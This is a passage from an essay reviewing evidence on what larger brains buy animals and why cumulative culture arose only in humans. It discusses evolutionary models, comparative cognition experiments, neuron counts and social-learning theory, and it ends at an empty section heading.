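Laughlin doubts that any of this sets a hard limit on intelligence and expects diminishing returns instead. That seems right for brains built from neurons, but nobody has measured how fast the returns fall. This evidence for a weak cognitive return is the best that the biology of brain costs offers, and it depends on the properties of axons and membranes.

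### Models of the human case

Only one lineage evolved a human-sized brain, so statistics can't easily show why. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built a mathematical model in which a growing female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills that bring in food. They varied the challenges she faced, and a human-sized brain and body evolved when 60 percent of the challenges involved facing nature alone, 30 percent cooperating with a partner and 10 percent competition between groups.

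Contests between individuals did set off an arms race in brain size, which was the possibility that weakened Yudkowsky's inference from hominin brain growth. But given how much energy brain tissue needs, the race didn't end in human-sized brains and bodies. Cooperation made brains smaller, because a female with a skilled partner could rely on her partner's brain and put less energy into her own.

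González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used a model to reproduce the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. Four of them evolved in the model when the benefits of further skill levelled off quickly, but the other three, including *Homo sapiens*, required benefits that levelled off slowly. González-Forero suggests that culture could have made the benefits level off more slowly, since a skilled person can go on learning for longer if other people know more. The model doesn't include culture, so this is an interpretation, but it fits Henrich's view that a good learner gains most when there is a lot to learn.

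González-Forero also found that the brain grew as a by-product in the model. Natural selection acts directly only on the number of mature egg follicles, which determines fertility. The brain expands because the genes that lead to a larger brain also lead to more follicles later in life. A female still needs a brain, since without one she would learn no skills and starve. But if two females had the same number of follicles, the one with the larger brain would have no further advantage.

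That result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The chance of surviving is the same at every age and for every brain, so a cleverer female can't live longer by avoiding predators. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, acknowledge that these are strong simplifications and propose testing rival models against the same fossil and growth data. The KLI, the Austrian research institute where González-Forero works, adds that confirming the by-product explanation would require at least comparing it with models in which selection favours cognition.

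*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents one rival model, in which brains grow because they store and manage knowledge, much of it learned from others. Another, *A model for brain life history evolution*, a forerunner of González-Forero's later work, produced brains of ancient human size without including any social life beyond a mother's care or any explicit culture. If such different assumptions can all produce large brains, getting the size right is weak evidence for any one of them.

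### Brains that stayed small when costs fell

Isler and van Schaik tested how much of the variation in primate brain size their account could explain. After correcting for body size, they found that maximum lifespan and diet quality together accounted for about 43 percent of the variation. When they replaced diet quality with the stability of the diet through the year and added newborn size, the figure rose to 79 percent. Adding group size and help with the young raised it to 82.5 percent.

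Costs may explain less than four fifths of brain size. Isler and van Schaik point out that a rich diet could have allowed a large brain to evolve, or clever animals could be better at finding rich food. Long life could likewise be a cause or a result of a large brain. A study of 1,104 mammal species found that hibernators have relatively small brains. This may be because they eat little or nothing for months and can't feed a larger brain, but they also have less need to be clever, because they sleep through the hardest season.

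The demands of a larger brain explain well why animals with similar opportunities differ. Heldstab and colleagues note that lemurs live in groups much as monkeys do but have smaller brains, and that birds that migrate farther have smaller brains than birds that stay put. Low benefit remains a serious possibility for animals that already meet those demands. Pilot whales, for example, can easily carry fat for lean times because they live in water. They maintain more cortical neurons than humans, so a shortage of brain tissue doesn't explain why they never developed technology.

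The other case is our own lineage. Hominin brains grew as diets improved and mothers got more help, as one would expect if the demands of a larger brain had been limiting its size. Yet they stopped growing before farming began, even though people could already cook, hunt large animals and share food. Energy was still scarce in bad years and birth was still dangerous, which could explain why growth stopped. Another possible explanation is that a slightly better brain no longer helped much once people could copy what their neighbours knew.

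If human brains have since shrunk, it becomes more plausible that a larger brain brought little benefit. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that human brains became smaller around 3,000 years ago, perhaps because people in complex societies could leave more of the thinking to others. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that more than half of the skulls in the data came from the last century and only 23 from the relevant period, and they found no decline. DeSilva's team still argues that brains shrank but treats the date as uncertain. Even a confirmed decline would be hard to interpret, because human bodies also became smaller after the Ice Age, and smaller bodies usually have smaller brains.

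## What a larger brain buys

Larger brains evolved in many lineages despite their disadvantages, so they probably brought some benefit. Most experiments set animals puzzles, which test only the cognitive return. Records of animals released in new places give some evidence about the fitness return. A runaway also depends on whether each gain brings more than the one before it, and the evidence on that question is the thinnest.

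### Cups, tubes and puzzle boxes

MacLean and colleagues (2014) ran one of the largest experiments on brain size and ability, with 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates. They used two tests of self-control. In the first, an experimenter hid food several times under the same one of three cups, then moved it to another cup while the animal watched. Animals that went to the old cup failed. In the second, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube and then faced a transparent one. To pass, it had to go round to the end instead of bumping into the tube's wall. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of how well a species did. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that live in larger groups did not.

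The result depends a good deal on the animals and the test. The 2025 reanalysis *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the cup test, and that the elephants, which had the largest brains in the sample, did not. In mammals other than monkeys and apes, brain size didn't predict cup test scores, although it was linked to tube test scores outside the primates.

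Birds fit the pattern badly. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, ravens passed the tube test on every trial, as chimpanzees do, though chimpanzee brains are about 26 times as large. Great tits, which weigh less than 20 grams, also score high, according to *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*. Parrots do poorly on the test, yet they are among the best animals at turning down a small reward to wait for a larger one. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* therefore raises the possibility that the tube test is at fault. *The comparative science of “self-control”* similarly argues that scores from the whole experiment can't show how self-control evolved, because holding back a movement is only one kind of inhibition.

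In a study published in 2016, the biologist Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues chose a problem closer to finding food in the wild. They took steel mesh boxes to nine North American zoos and offered them to 140 carnivores of 39 species. Each box held the animal's favourite food, from bamboo to dead baby goats, behind a door with a sliding bolt. Forty-nine animals opened the door. Species with larger brains for their body size did better, but group-living species did no better than solitary ones.

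In the table, a relative brain size of zero means the brain is as large as expected for body size among the species in the experiment. Positive numbers mean the brain is larger than expected.

| Family | Animals tested | Share that opened the box | Average relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears | 13 | 69% | 0.20 |
| Raccoons and relatives | 13 | 54% | 0.08 |
| Weasels, otters and relatives | 17 | 47% | −0.01 |
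| Cats | 52 | 29% | −0.09 |
| Hyenas | 7 | 29% | −0.19 |
| Dogs, wolves and foxes | 25 | 24% | 0.19 |
| Mongooses | 5 | 0% | −0.42 |

Bears and dogs have almost the same relative brain size, but the bears were nearly three times as likely to succeed, so brain size wasn't the only thing that mattered. The researchers could estimate its effect only very roughly, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 16.3 on their scale, because they used only one task and tested between one and nine animals per species.

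An animal may do well on any single test because it has good eyesight, nimble hands or a taste for the bait. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, tried to avoid this problem by combining results from 30 test procedures of nine kinds, which earlier researchers had used on 24 genera of primates. In one test, the animal had to work food along a bent wire, and in another it had to choose which of several crossed strings led to food. Some genera, above all the great apes, did better than others across the different kinds of problem, and none stood out on only one kind.

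Deaner and other colleagues then compared these overall scores with eight measures of brain size. *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that the sizes of the whole brain and the neocortex predicted the scores well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. This is better evidence of a general ability than either of the other experiments, because a monkey that dislikes one piece of apparatus is unlikely to dislike all of them. But it covers only primates, and Deaner thought that some correction for body size was probably necessary.

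So absolute brain size was the best predictor in primates, and relative size was the best in carnivores. In songbirds, *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that both were associated with better problem-solving. Part of the disagreement may be statistical. Body size accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in primate brain size, according to *Whatever you want*, so correcting for it leaves little variation to analyse, and measurement error makes up a larger share of what remains.

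A larger brain also does more than solve problems. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) found that brain size in primates predicts sensory and motor abilities about as well as it predicts cognition. A lineage could have evolved a larger brain mainly for sharper vision or finer hand control, and become better at solving problems as a result.

Among close relatives, the evidence linking brain size to ability is fairly good. Dog breeds with larger brains did better on a test of self-control, and guppies bred for larger brains learned some tasks faster. The link is unreliable in comparisons between major groups of animals. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, still calls the link between brain size and ability "highly controversial".

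### Neuron counts and the scaled-up primate

One reason is that neuron density varies between groups of animals. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a quick way to count neurons. Researchers dissolve brain tissue until only the cell nuclei remain, stain the nuclei that came from neurons, and count those in a sample of the liquid. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. A typical primate brain of that size would have about 93 billion, so by this measure the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger.

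What this implies about returns depends on what else changed. Humans have about 2.6 times as many neurons as gorillas. If the extra neurons were the only important difference, then less than tripling the number of neurons took a lineage from an ape's abilities to ours, which is an enormous cognitive return. But a neuron count doesn't show how the neurons connect or how long they stay open to learning, so "scaled-up primate" is well supported as a description of our cell numbers and much less so as a description of our minds. Yudkowsky's argument that hominin brains became better designed as well as larger could still be right, because better wiring wouldn't change the count.

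Crows and parrots fit the idea that the number of neurons matters more than brain size. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) found that these birds have an unusually high share of their neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, which corresponds roughly to the mammalian cortex. Large parrots and crows have at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that bird species with more neurons in the pallium also tend to innovate more.

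Pigeons have only about one seventeenth as many of these neurons as ravens. In very similar tests across five areas, including short-term memory and number, apes and crows did equally well in all five, and pigeons matched them in three. Pigeons mostly seem to learn more slowly and to have more trouble applying a rule to a new situation. If that holds more widely, extra neurons may do more for how fast and flexibly an animal learns than for what it can eventually master.

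The carnivores are harder to explain. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* argues that the number of cortical neurons largely determines a species' cognitive abilities. By its counts, a golden retriever has more cortical neurons than a lion or a brown bear, and the bear has only about as many as a cat, whose cortex is a tenth of the size. The dog family should therefore have beaten bears at the puzzle box, but bears did better. However, the test used zoo animals such as wolves and foxes, not retrievers, and an animal could also open the box by turning it until the bolt fell open, which is easier for a bear.

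Elephants and whales are the usual objection to any simple measure. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that they devote more brain tissue to bodily functions, so their larger bodies may account for part of the difference. Elephants are less of a problem for neuron counts, because so few of their neurons are in the cortex. Pilot whales remain a serious problem. Each of their cortical neurons may contribute less, or they may be cleverer than anyone has shown, since it would be hard to give a pilot whale most of the tests described here.

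### Toddlers and apes

If humans differ from apes mainly in general brainpower, even small children should outperform apes at every kind of problem. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The 16 tasks covered physical problems, such as tracking hidden food or choosing the right tool, and social ones, such as following a pointing finger or copying a solution.

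The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 percent of the physical problems right, and the orangutans about 59 percent. On the social problems the children got about 74 percent right, roughly twice as many as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a specialised set of social skills, which appear early and let children learn what their group knows. Henrich holds a similar view, that human brains are built for learning from others.

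The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The children were two and a half, while the chimpanzees were about ten on average, so toddlers with most of their development ahead of them were up against much older apes.
- A human experimenter tested everyone. The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children therefore dealt with a member of their own species and the apes did not.
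- The apes lived in sanctuaries, where many had arrived as orphans. The children had grown up in families that pointed at things and talked to them all day.

The last two may make the social gap look larger than it is. Age matters more for the physical result. In 2014 Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues compared 48 children with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos, all between two and four years old. At two, the children and the apes did about equally well on physical problems. By four, the children had moved ahead, while the apes had not improved. The tie in the 2007 experiment therefore holds only for a short period of childhood. The children's later lead may not come from a better brain alone, because a four-year-old has also had two more years of human company.

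The battery may also not be sensitive enough to answer the question. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that researchers have since given all or part of it to ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same of ravens. Since macaques, ravens and chimpanzees score about the same on the battery, we can't expect it to measure how far ahead of them an adult human is.

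### Differences among people

Brain size also varies among people, and scans can measure it while they are alive. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues published a study of 13,608 British adults, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. After adjusting for age, sex, height, social background and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a reasoning test. Brain volume thus accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in scores.

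Families with larger-brained children might also be better fed or better educated, so comparing siblings is more informative. James Lee and colleagues did this with 1,022 people, also in 2019. The sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. Earlier sibling studies had found no link, but each had fewer than 100 participants. The link is small, but probably real and at least partly causal. It does not hold between men and women, who show no consistent difference in IQ even though men have larger brains on average.

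It is tempting to conclude that extra brain tissue does little for intelligence. A rough calculation shows why that would be a mistake. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and brain volume among people of the same sex has one of about 100 millilitres. A correlation of 0.19 then gives

0.19 × 15 ≈ 2.9 IQ points per 100 ml

A chimpanzee's brain is about 950 millilitres smaller than a human's. If the relationship between brain size and IQ among humans extended to chimpanzees, their average IQ would be about 73. People with an IQ of 73 can hold a conversation and often keep a job, and no chimpanzee comes close to doing either.

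So either the line isn't straight, or something besides size separates the two species, or both. People's brains share nearly the same design and differ in size for many reasons that have little to do with how well they work. During hominin evolution, selection changed size and design together over millions of years. The correlation among people therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a larger brain did for our ancestors. The gap between the species doesn't show that extra tissue alone has high returns either, since nobody knows how much of the gap comes from design and culture.

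### What ability is worth in the wild

People have often released birds in new places, usually for hunting or decoration, and recorded which populations survived. In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues analyzed more than 600 of these releases and found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. Those species also tend to find more new ways of feeding, which the researchers took as the reason for their success.

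Bird introductions are the nearest thing to a field experiment on the fitness return to a larger brain. But people chose which birds to release, where and in what numbers, and it is difficult to correct for all of those choices. The evidence is stronger because the pattern recurs in other animals. Sol and colleagues later found it in mammals, and *Smart Moves* reports it in reptiles and amphibians in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, possibly because food is scarce there and a large brain needs a lot of energy. The advantage can also disappear within a single group. *How to behave when marooned* reports that brain size didn't predict which of 40 species of crows and ravens had colonised islands.

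Large brains also seem to help animals in their usual habitats. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* compared adult death rates in 220 bird species, using data from more than 300 wild populations, and found lower rates in species with larger brains. Fitness also depends on reproduction, though, and larger-brained mammals have fewer young each year.

Bird species with large brains are unusually common in cold places where conditions change a lot, as one would expect if intelligence helps animals cope with change. But *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that grouse live in such places all year round with fairly small brains. Intelligence therefore improves fitness, but how much depends on how an animal makes its living, and a lineage can survive without evolving a larger brain.

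### Whether the gains grow

None of these studies can show whether returns speed up or slow down as brains get larger. One obstacle is that the tests have a maximum score. A raven that passes every trial can't score any higher, so the benefit of a larger brain seems to disappear at the top of the scale, whatever happens to the underlying ability.

Even without a ceiling, whether returns diminish depends on the scale, as it did with chess ratings. Suppose three hypothetical species have brains of 100, 200 and 400 grams and solve 50, 80 and 95 percent of the problems in a test. The first doubling adds 30 percentage points and the second only 15, which looks like diminishing returns. But the odds of solving a problem are 1 to 1 for the first species, 4 to 1 for the second and 19 to 1 for the third. The first doubling multiplies the odds by 4 and the second by nearly 5, which looks like slightly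 rising returns.

The usual methods also remove the information needed to tell how much a larger brain adds. Deaner and colleagues worked from rankings, so a chimpanzee that narrowly beats a macaque counts the same as one that beats it by a wide margin. Researchers often compare scores with the logarithm of brain size, where a straight line means that every doubling adds the same amount. Each extra gram then adds less than the last, but that follows from the shape of line they chose to fit.

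Breeding experiments could in principle do better, because researchers could keep selecting one lineage for larger brains and give every generation the same tests. So far, the guppy lines differ enough in brain size for researchers to detect an effect, but far too little to show how performance changes as brains get steadily larger.

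## Why cumulative culture took off in only one lineage

On Henrich's account, extra brainpower is worth more to an animal whose neighbours know a lot. Few animals have such neighbours, even though learning from others is common. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) cites a review that found 97 cases in which feeding habits differed between groups because of social learning, in animals as varied as baboons, sparrows, lizards and fish. But nearly all animal traditions are behaviours that an animal could also learn by itself. Songbirds are the clearest exception, because their dialects build up over generations, but most songbirds copy little besides song.

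### The start-up problem

A young monkey that follows its mother will come to eat much as she does, even if it never watches her eat, because she leads it to the same trees. Boyd and Richerson argue that this kind of learning can preserve a habit but can't improve it. Suppose a few early hominins discover how to strike sharp flakes from a stone, and their companions, who spend time near the same stones, discover it too. If one of them finds a better way to strike, the improvement is lost when the inventor dies, because everyone else still has to discover flaking for themselves. The improvement lasts only if others watch how the inventor does it and start from there.

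Learning by watching probably takes special mental equipment, which itself reduces the number of surviving offspring. Suppose a skill gives every 100 animals 10 extra surviving offspring, but in one generation out of 100 the environment changes and makes the skill useless. A copier watches one random member of the previous generation, and tries to work the skill out alone if that animal has nothing to teach. The table uses Boyd and Richerson's formulas to show how many extra offspring per 100 animals the ability to copy brings in this case, before subtracting the offspring lost because of the equipment.

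| Chance of working the skill out alone | Gain for the first copier | Gain once everyone copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (easy skill) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 5% (hard skill) | 0.5 | 7.9 |

When the skill is hard, the first copier nearly always watches an animal that doesn't have it. Once everyone copies, the few who work it out pass it on, and on average about 84 percent of the population has it. If the ability to copy leaves animals with 2 fewer offspring per 100, it will spread when the skill is easy. It can't start to spread when the skill is hard, even though it would eventually bring a far larger benefit. Boyd and Richerson call this an "adaptive valley", and Henrich calls it the start-up problem.

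The valley also appears in Boyd and Richerson's other model, in which a behaviour can keep improving beyond what any individual could learn. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* finds it too, for animals that prefer to copy others like themselves. Over a sizable range of costs, copying survives once it is common but can't spread while it is rare.

Boyd and Richerson think our ancestors probably became able to learn by watching as a side effect of an ability that had evolved for another purpose. An ape that understands what others want and believe can predict what they will do, which is useful from the start. The same understanding also lets it see what another ape is trying to do with a stone. General cleverness doesn't seem to be enough, since capuchins are clever, sociable tool users but did not learn by watching in the laboratory studies available in 1996.

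*The transition from animal to human culture* proposes a different route to cumulative culture. When a community of apes splits, each half keeps the whole way of life, so a system of simple practices can be passed down and improve even if no individual is good at copying. On this view, chimpanzees do this too, but only *Homo* had large carcasses to organise such a system around. The idea is hard to test because fossils preserve very little about how ancient groups divided.

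Greater intelligence can even make animals less likely to learn from each other. According to *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, animals that know very little have neighbours who aren't worth copying, and animals that can find out everything they need on their own don't have to copy anyone. Social learning develops reliably only between these extremes. So a lineage could evolve better brains for a long time without getting any closer to human culture.

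### How much a population has to keep

Once copying exists, its accuracy determines how much knowledge a population can hold. Suppose a population invents 10 techniques in each generation and keeps a fixed share of its old ones. The total levels off when losses match inventions:

eventual number of techniques = 10 / share lost per generation

The last column of the table adds a second source of new techniques: every 100 existing ones inspire 5 more per generation.

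| Share of old techniques kept | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventual total | Eventual total if old techniques inspire new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| 90% | 65 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 99% | 96 | 634 | 1,000 | no limit |

Keeping 99 percent of techniques instead of 90 percent makes the eventual total ten times as large, even if nobody becomes more inventive. But if the rate of invention is fixed, the total always levels off. A true threshold exists only when old techniques help produce new ones, and in this example it is 95 percent. A population that keeps less than that reaches a ceiling, while one that keeps more gains techniques faster than it loses them for as long as the pattern holds.

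Accurate copying alone may not preserve even one skill. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, consider learners who each copy only one individual. If everyone starts with a skill and each learner has a 90 percent chance of picking it up from a skilled individual, only 35 percent of the population has it after ten generations. Natural selection could keep the skill in 90 percent of the population only if the skill more than doubled its owners' survival time. Individuals who rediscovered the skill could make up for the losses instead, but then nearly half the animals would have to be able to find it alone, and copying would hardly matter.

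Having several models changes the result. A skill can persist in a large population if

chance of learning it from one skilled model × number of models > 1

Suppose each animal can learn a skill from two others, with the same chance of learning it from each one that has it. If that chance is 45 percent, the skill dies out. At 55 percent it persists in a third of the population, and at 70 percent in about four fifths. If each animal can learn from ten others, a chance of 23 percent is enough to keep the skill in 90 percent of the population. Whether a skill persists therefore depends on how many others an animal can learn from as well as on how well it learns.

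Young apes and monkeys may learn from too few adults for culture to accumulate. Enquist and colleagues cite a survey of primate studies in which 33 of 46 reports of young animals learning from adults involved infants and their mothers. But the share was similar among Maya boys, who learned to hunt from their fathers in 64 percent of cases. Accurate copying probably matters too. Enquist and colleagues suggest that long training can make human copying almost perfect for some skills. Birdsong is among the most accurate traditions in other animals, yet it has an error rate of 15 to 25 percent per generation, even with several tutors.

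In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a population's whole stock of techniques. At each of 5,000 steps, the population either invented a basic technique, combined two existing ones, modified one or lost one. Small reductions in the rate of loss were enough to start a build-up of increasingly complex techniques. Combination and modification had less influence, and invention from scratch seemed unimportant.

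Part of this result comes from the design of the simulation. In the main version, exactly one of the four events had to happen at each step, so a lower chance of loss automatically meant a higher chance of a gain. A version without that link gave broadly similar results, which makes the finding more convincing. Individual ability still matters, because combining and modifying techniques also requires it.

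Experiments with people support the models. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes laboratory chains in which each participant passes a paper plane, hand axe or basket on to the next. The product is more likely to improve along the chain when participants can teach or talk to each other.

Accurate copying seems to have large effects, yet it has rarely evolved. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that crude copying evolves more easily. Selection favours crude copying where individual learning is demanding and infrequent, and it works well when skills are simple and problems are easy. In another simulation, *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers*, simple social learning was enough to give groups different traditions, but improvements built up only when the foragers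 could learn by watching and their tasks were very difficult. Animals that can get by easily may therefore have little use for the kind of learning that could eventually have let them develop much more advanced skills.

### A loop between brains and knowledge

In the cultural brain model of Muthukrishna and colleagues, brains evolve along with the knowledge they hold. The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten animals and runs for 200,000 generations, which would be 5 to 6 million years for humans. Each animal inherits a brain size, which limits how much it can know, and a tendency to learn alone or from others. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 percent risk of dying before it reproduces, and one with a brain of size 100 and no knowledge always dies. Knowledge lowers that risk, increases the number of offspring and lets the group grow.

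Under some conditions, these assumptions produce runaway growth in group size, knowledge and brain size. Larger groups hold more knowledge, so good copiers have more to learn and those with larger brains have more to store. What they learn allows the group to grow again. But a social learner born with a larger brain than its parents doesn't benefit from the extra capacity if nobody around it knows enough to fill it.

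The runaway started only when four conditions were met. Copying had to be very accurate. The animals' ancestors had to be good at learning alone, though not so good that copying was pointless. Knowledge had to improve survival in their environment. And the most knowledgeable individuals could have only modestly more offspring than the rest. Where a few of them produced most of the offspring, the animals usually evolved large brains and learned alone, and the population often died out.

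The model requires very accurate copying. If the simulation starts with animals that already learn from one another, a learner needs to pick up more than about 85 percent of what the animal it copies knows. If it starts with animals that learn alone, which the researchers consider more realistic, the requirement rises to nearly 100 percent. They acknowledge that they deliberately put social learning at a disadvantage, so the real requirement may be lower. But if it is anywhere near that high, our ancestors must first have become good copiers for some other reason, as Boyd and Richerson supposed.

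A runaway in a simulation shows only that one could happen. The researchers compared the simulated species with real primates, and the match is uneven. Among simulated species that rely mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in primates. The correlation between brain size and length of youth is 0.17 in these simulated species and 0.61 in primates, although the two measures of youth aren't quite the same. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also reports a runaway in simulations, which was more likely when some of the copied behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

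### Puzzle boxes and old habits

In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave a three-stage puzzle box to groups of young children, chimpanzees and capuchins. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* explains that longer sequences of actions earned better rewards. One of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage after 30 hours, and no capuchin had after 53. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the children often imitated, taught and shared with one another, while the researchers saw no such behaviour in the chimpanzees or capuchins.

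Dean and colleagues concluded that these social skills together made human culture cumulative. The experiment fits that view, but it can't rule out the simpler explanation that children did better partly because they are better at working out puzzle boxes. Wobber and Herrmann found that children of about four also do better than apes of the same age on physical problems.

Chimpanzees also tend to keep using a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to get a food token out of a box, then let them watch a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that had watched a skilled companion switched methods.

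Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, gave 167 children aged three to five a similar choice. Most of those who had learned the inefficient method switched after seeing a better one. But over repeated attempts, 85 percent of the children who had switched went back to the old method. This makes the difference between the species look smaller. Models of copying accuracy also leave out whether learners will give up an old method for a better one. If none do, a population will stagnate even if it copies perfectly.

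### Pigeons and migrating sheep

For *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups* (2017), Sasaki and Biro flew homing pigeons in pairs and regularly replaced the more experienced bird with one that had never flown the route. Across ten such chains, the routes became more efficient over the generations, and the later pairs did better than solo birds and pairs whose members never changed. Routes within a chain also resembled one another more than routes from different chains, so the newcomers must have learned something from their partners.

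The pigeons may have improved their routes without understanding much. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced the improvement in simulated navigators that had no sophisticated communication or thought. Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, also traced it to a simple mechanism. When two birds compromise on a direction, for instance, their separate errors partly cancel out.

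Wild animals can improve their routes too. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* describes bighorn sheep that people had moved to new areas. A population that had lived in its area for more than 200 years migrated twice as efficiently as one that had lived in its area for at most 35. Such routes improve over generations, but only up to a limit, because a pigeon's route can't get shorter than a straight line home.

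### Skills that animals can learn but did not invent

Two studies from 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to discover alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in total, a box and everything they needed to open it. None succeeded in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group to open the box, and 14 others learned to do it.

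Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found much the same in bumblebees. Their box opened in two steps, and only the second led to food. Bees without a demonstrator never opened it, and even the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. Yet a third of the bees that watched a trained demonstrator learned both steps without ever being rewarded for the first.

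A bumblebee's brain has about a million neurons, so an animal doesn't seem to need a large brain to learn something it couldn't invent. But in both experiments, people supplied the invention. Wild bees have no trainer to add a temporary reward, and a colony of untrained bees would have had nothing to copy. The results therefore show that animals can have part of what cumulative culture needs without ever starting to accumulate it.

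The psychologist Claudio Tennie has long argued that apes' traditions consist of "latent solutions", behaviours that each animal could work out alone under the right conditions. In his view, watching others makes the discovery more likely, but the animal doesn't copy the technique. This would explain why ape traditions don't improve, because each generation reinvents the same basic behaviour. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes a group of captive chimpanzees that saw no demonstrations and still found all but two of the methods for getting at some bait. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make*, researchers used six kinds of social help to try to teach four chimpanzees to make and use sharp stone flakes, but none learned. This failure fits Tennie's account, though four animals are too few to show what the species can do.

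The experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues is the best evidence against the strong version of Tennie's view, because so many chimpanzees failed to find the solution in three months. A defender could reply that a chimpanzee might have succeeded with more time, or that the 14 learners saw only which parts mattered and worked out the rest. These replies are possible, but if a defender can always ask for a longer trial, it becomes hard to say what result would count against the theory.

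### Chimpanzees that move between groups

In parts of the Congo region, some chimpanzees use a strong stick to dig down to an underground termite nest, then push in a plant stem whose end they have frayed into a brush. Such toolsets look as though one generation added to the work of another. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* by comparing the behaviour of chimpanzees from all four subspecies with genetic signs of recent migration between them. According to UZH News' *chimpanzee culture*, when a complex toolset and its simpler versions occurred at different sites, female migration had linked those sites in the past.

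Female chimpanzees usually leave their home group when they mature, so they could have carried techniques with them. Few other chimpanzees move between groups, and Gunasekaram and colleagues think this is why chimpanzee culture has remained at an early stage. They suggest that the genus *Homo* came to depend on exchanging ideas after its members began to move between groups more often.

This is a more direct test than comparing toolsets alone, but nobody has watched the toolsets develop. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes the same limitation in most evidence from the wild. Linked populations also have similar genes and often live in similar forests, and either could lead them to make similar tools. Still, the results make it more likely that chimpanzees have at least some cumulative culture.

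### Accumulation that stops

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) accept that animal culture accumulates and say that other forms of inheritance do too. A new leafcutter ant queen, for example, carries a piece of her mother's fungus garden to her own colony, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has diverged from its wild relatives. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) adds that the songs of humpback whales spread between groups and become more complex. Morgan, quoted in SciTechDaily, says that all these systems eventually run into constraints that stop them, while human culture "never has to stop".

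Their proposal fits the pigeon findings well. It also explains why finding another animal with a little cumulative culture does little to narrow the gap with humans. But calling human culture open-ended mostly describes what needs explaining, and no one can show that human culture will never reach a limit. Morgan suspects that other animals have trouble imagining long sequences of actions with smaller goals inside larger ones. If he is right, part of the explanation lies in individual brains, since a group can't pass on a ten-step recipe if its members can follow only three steps.

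### When the build-up began

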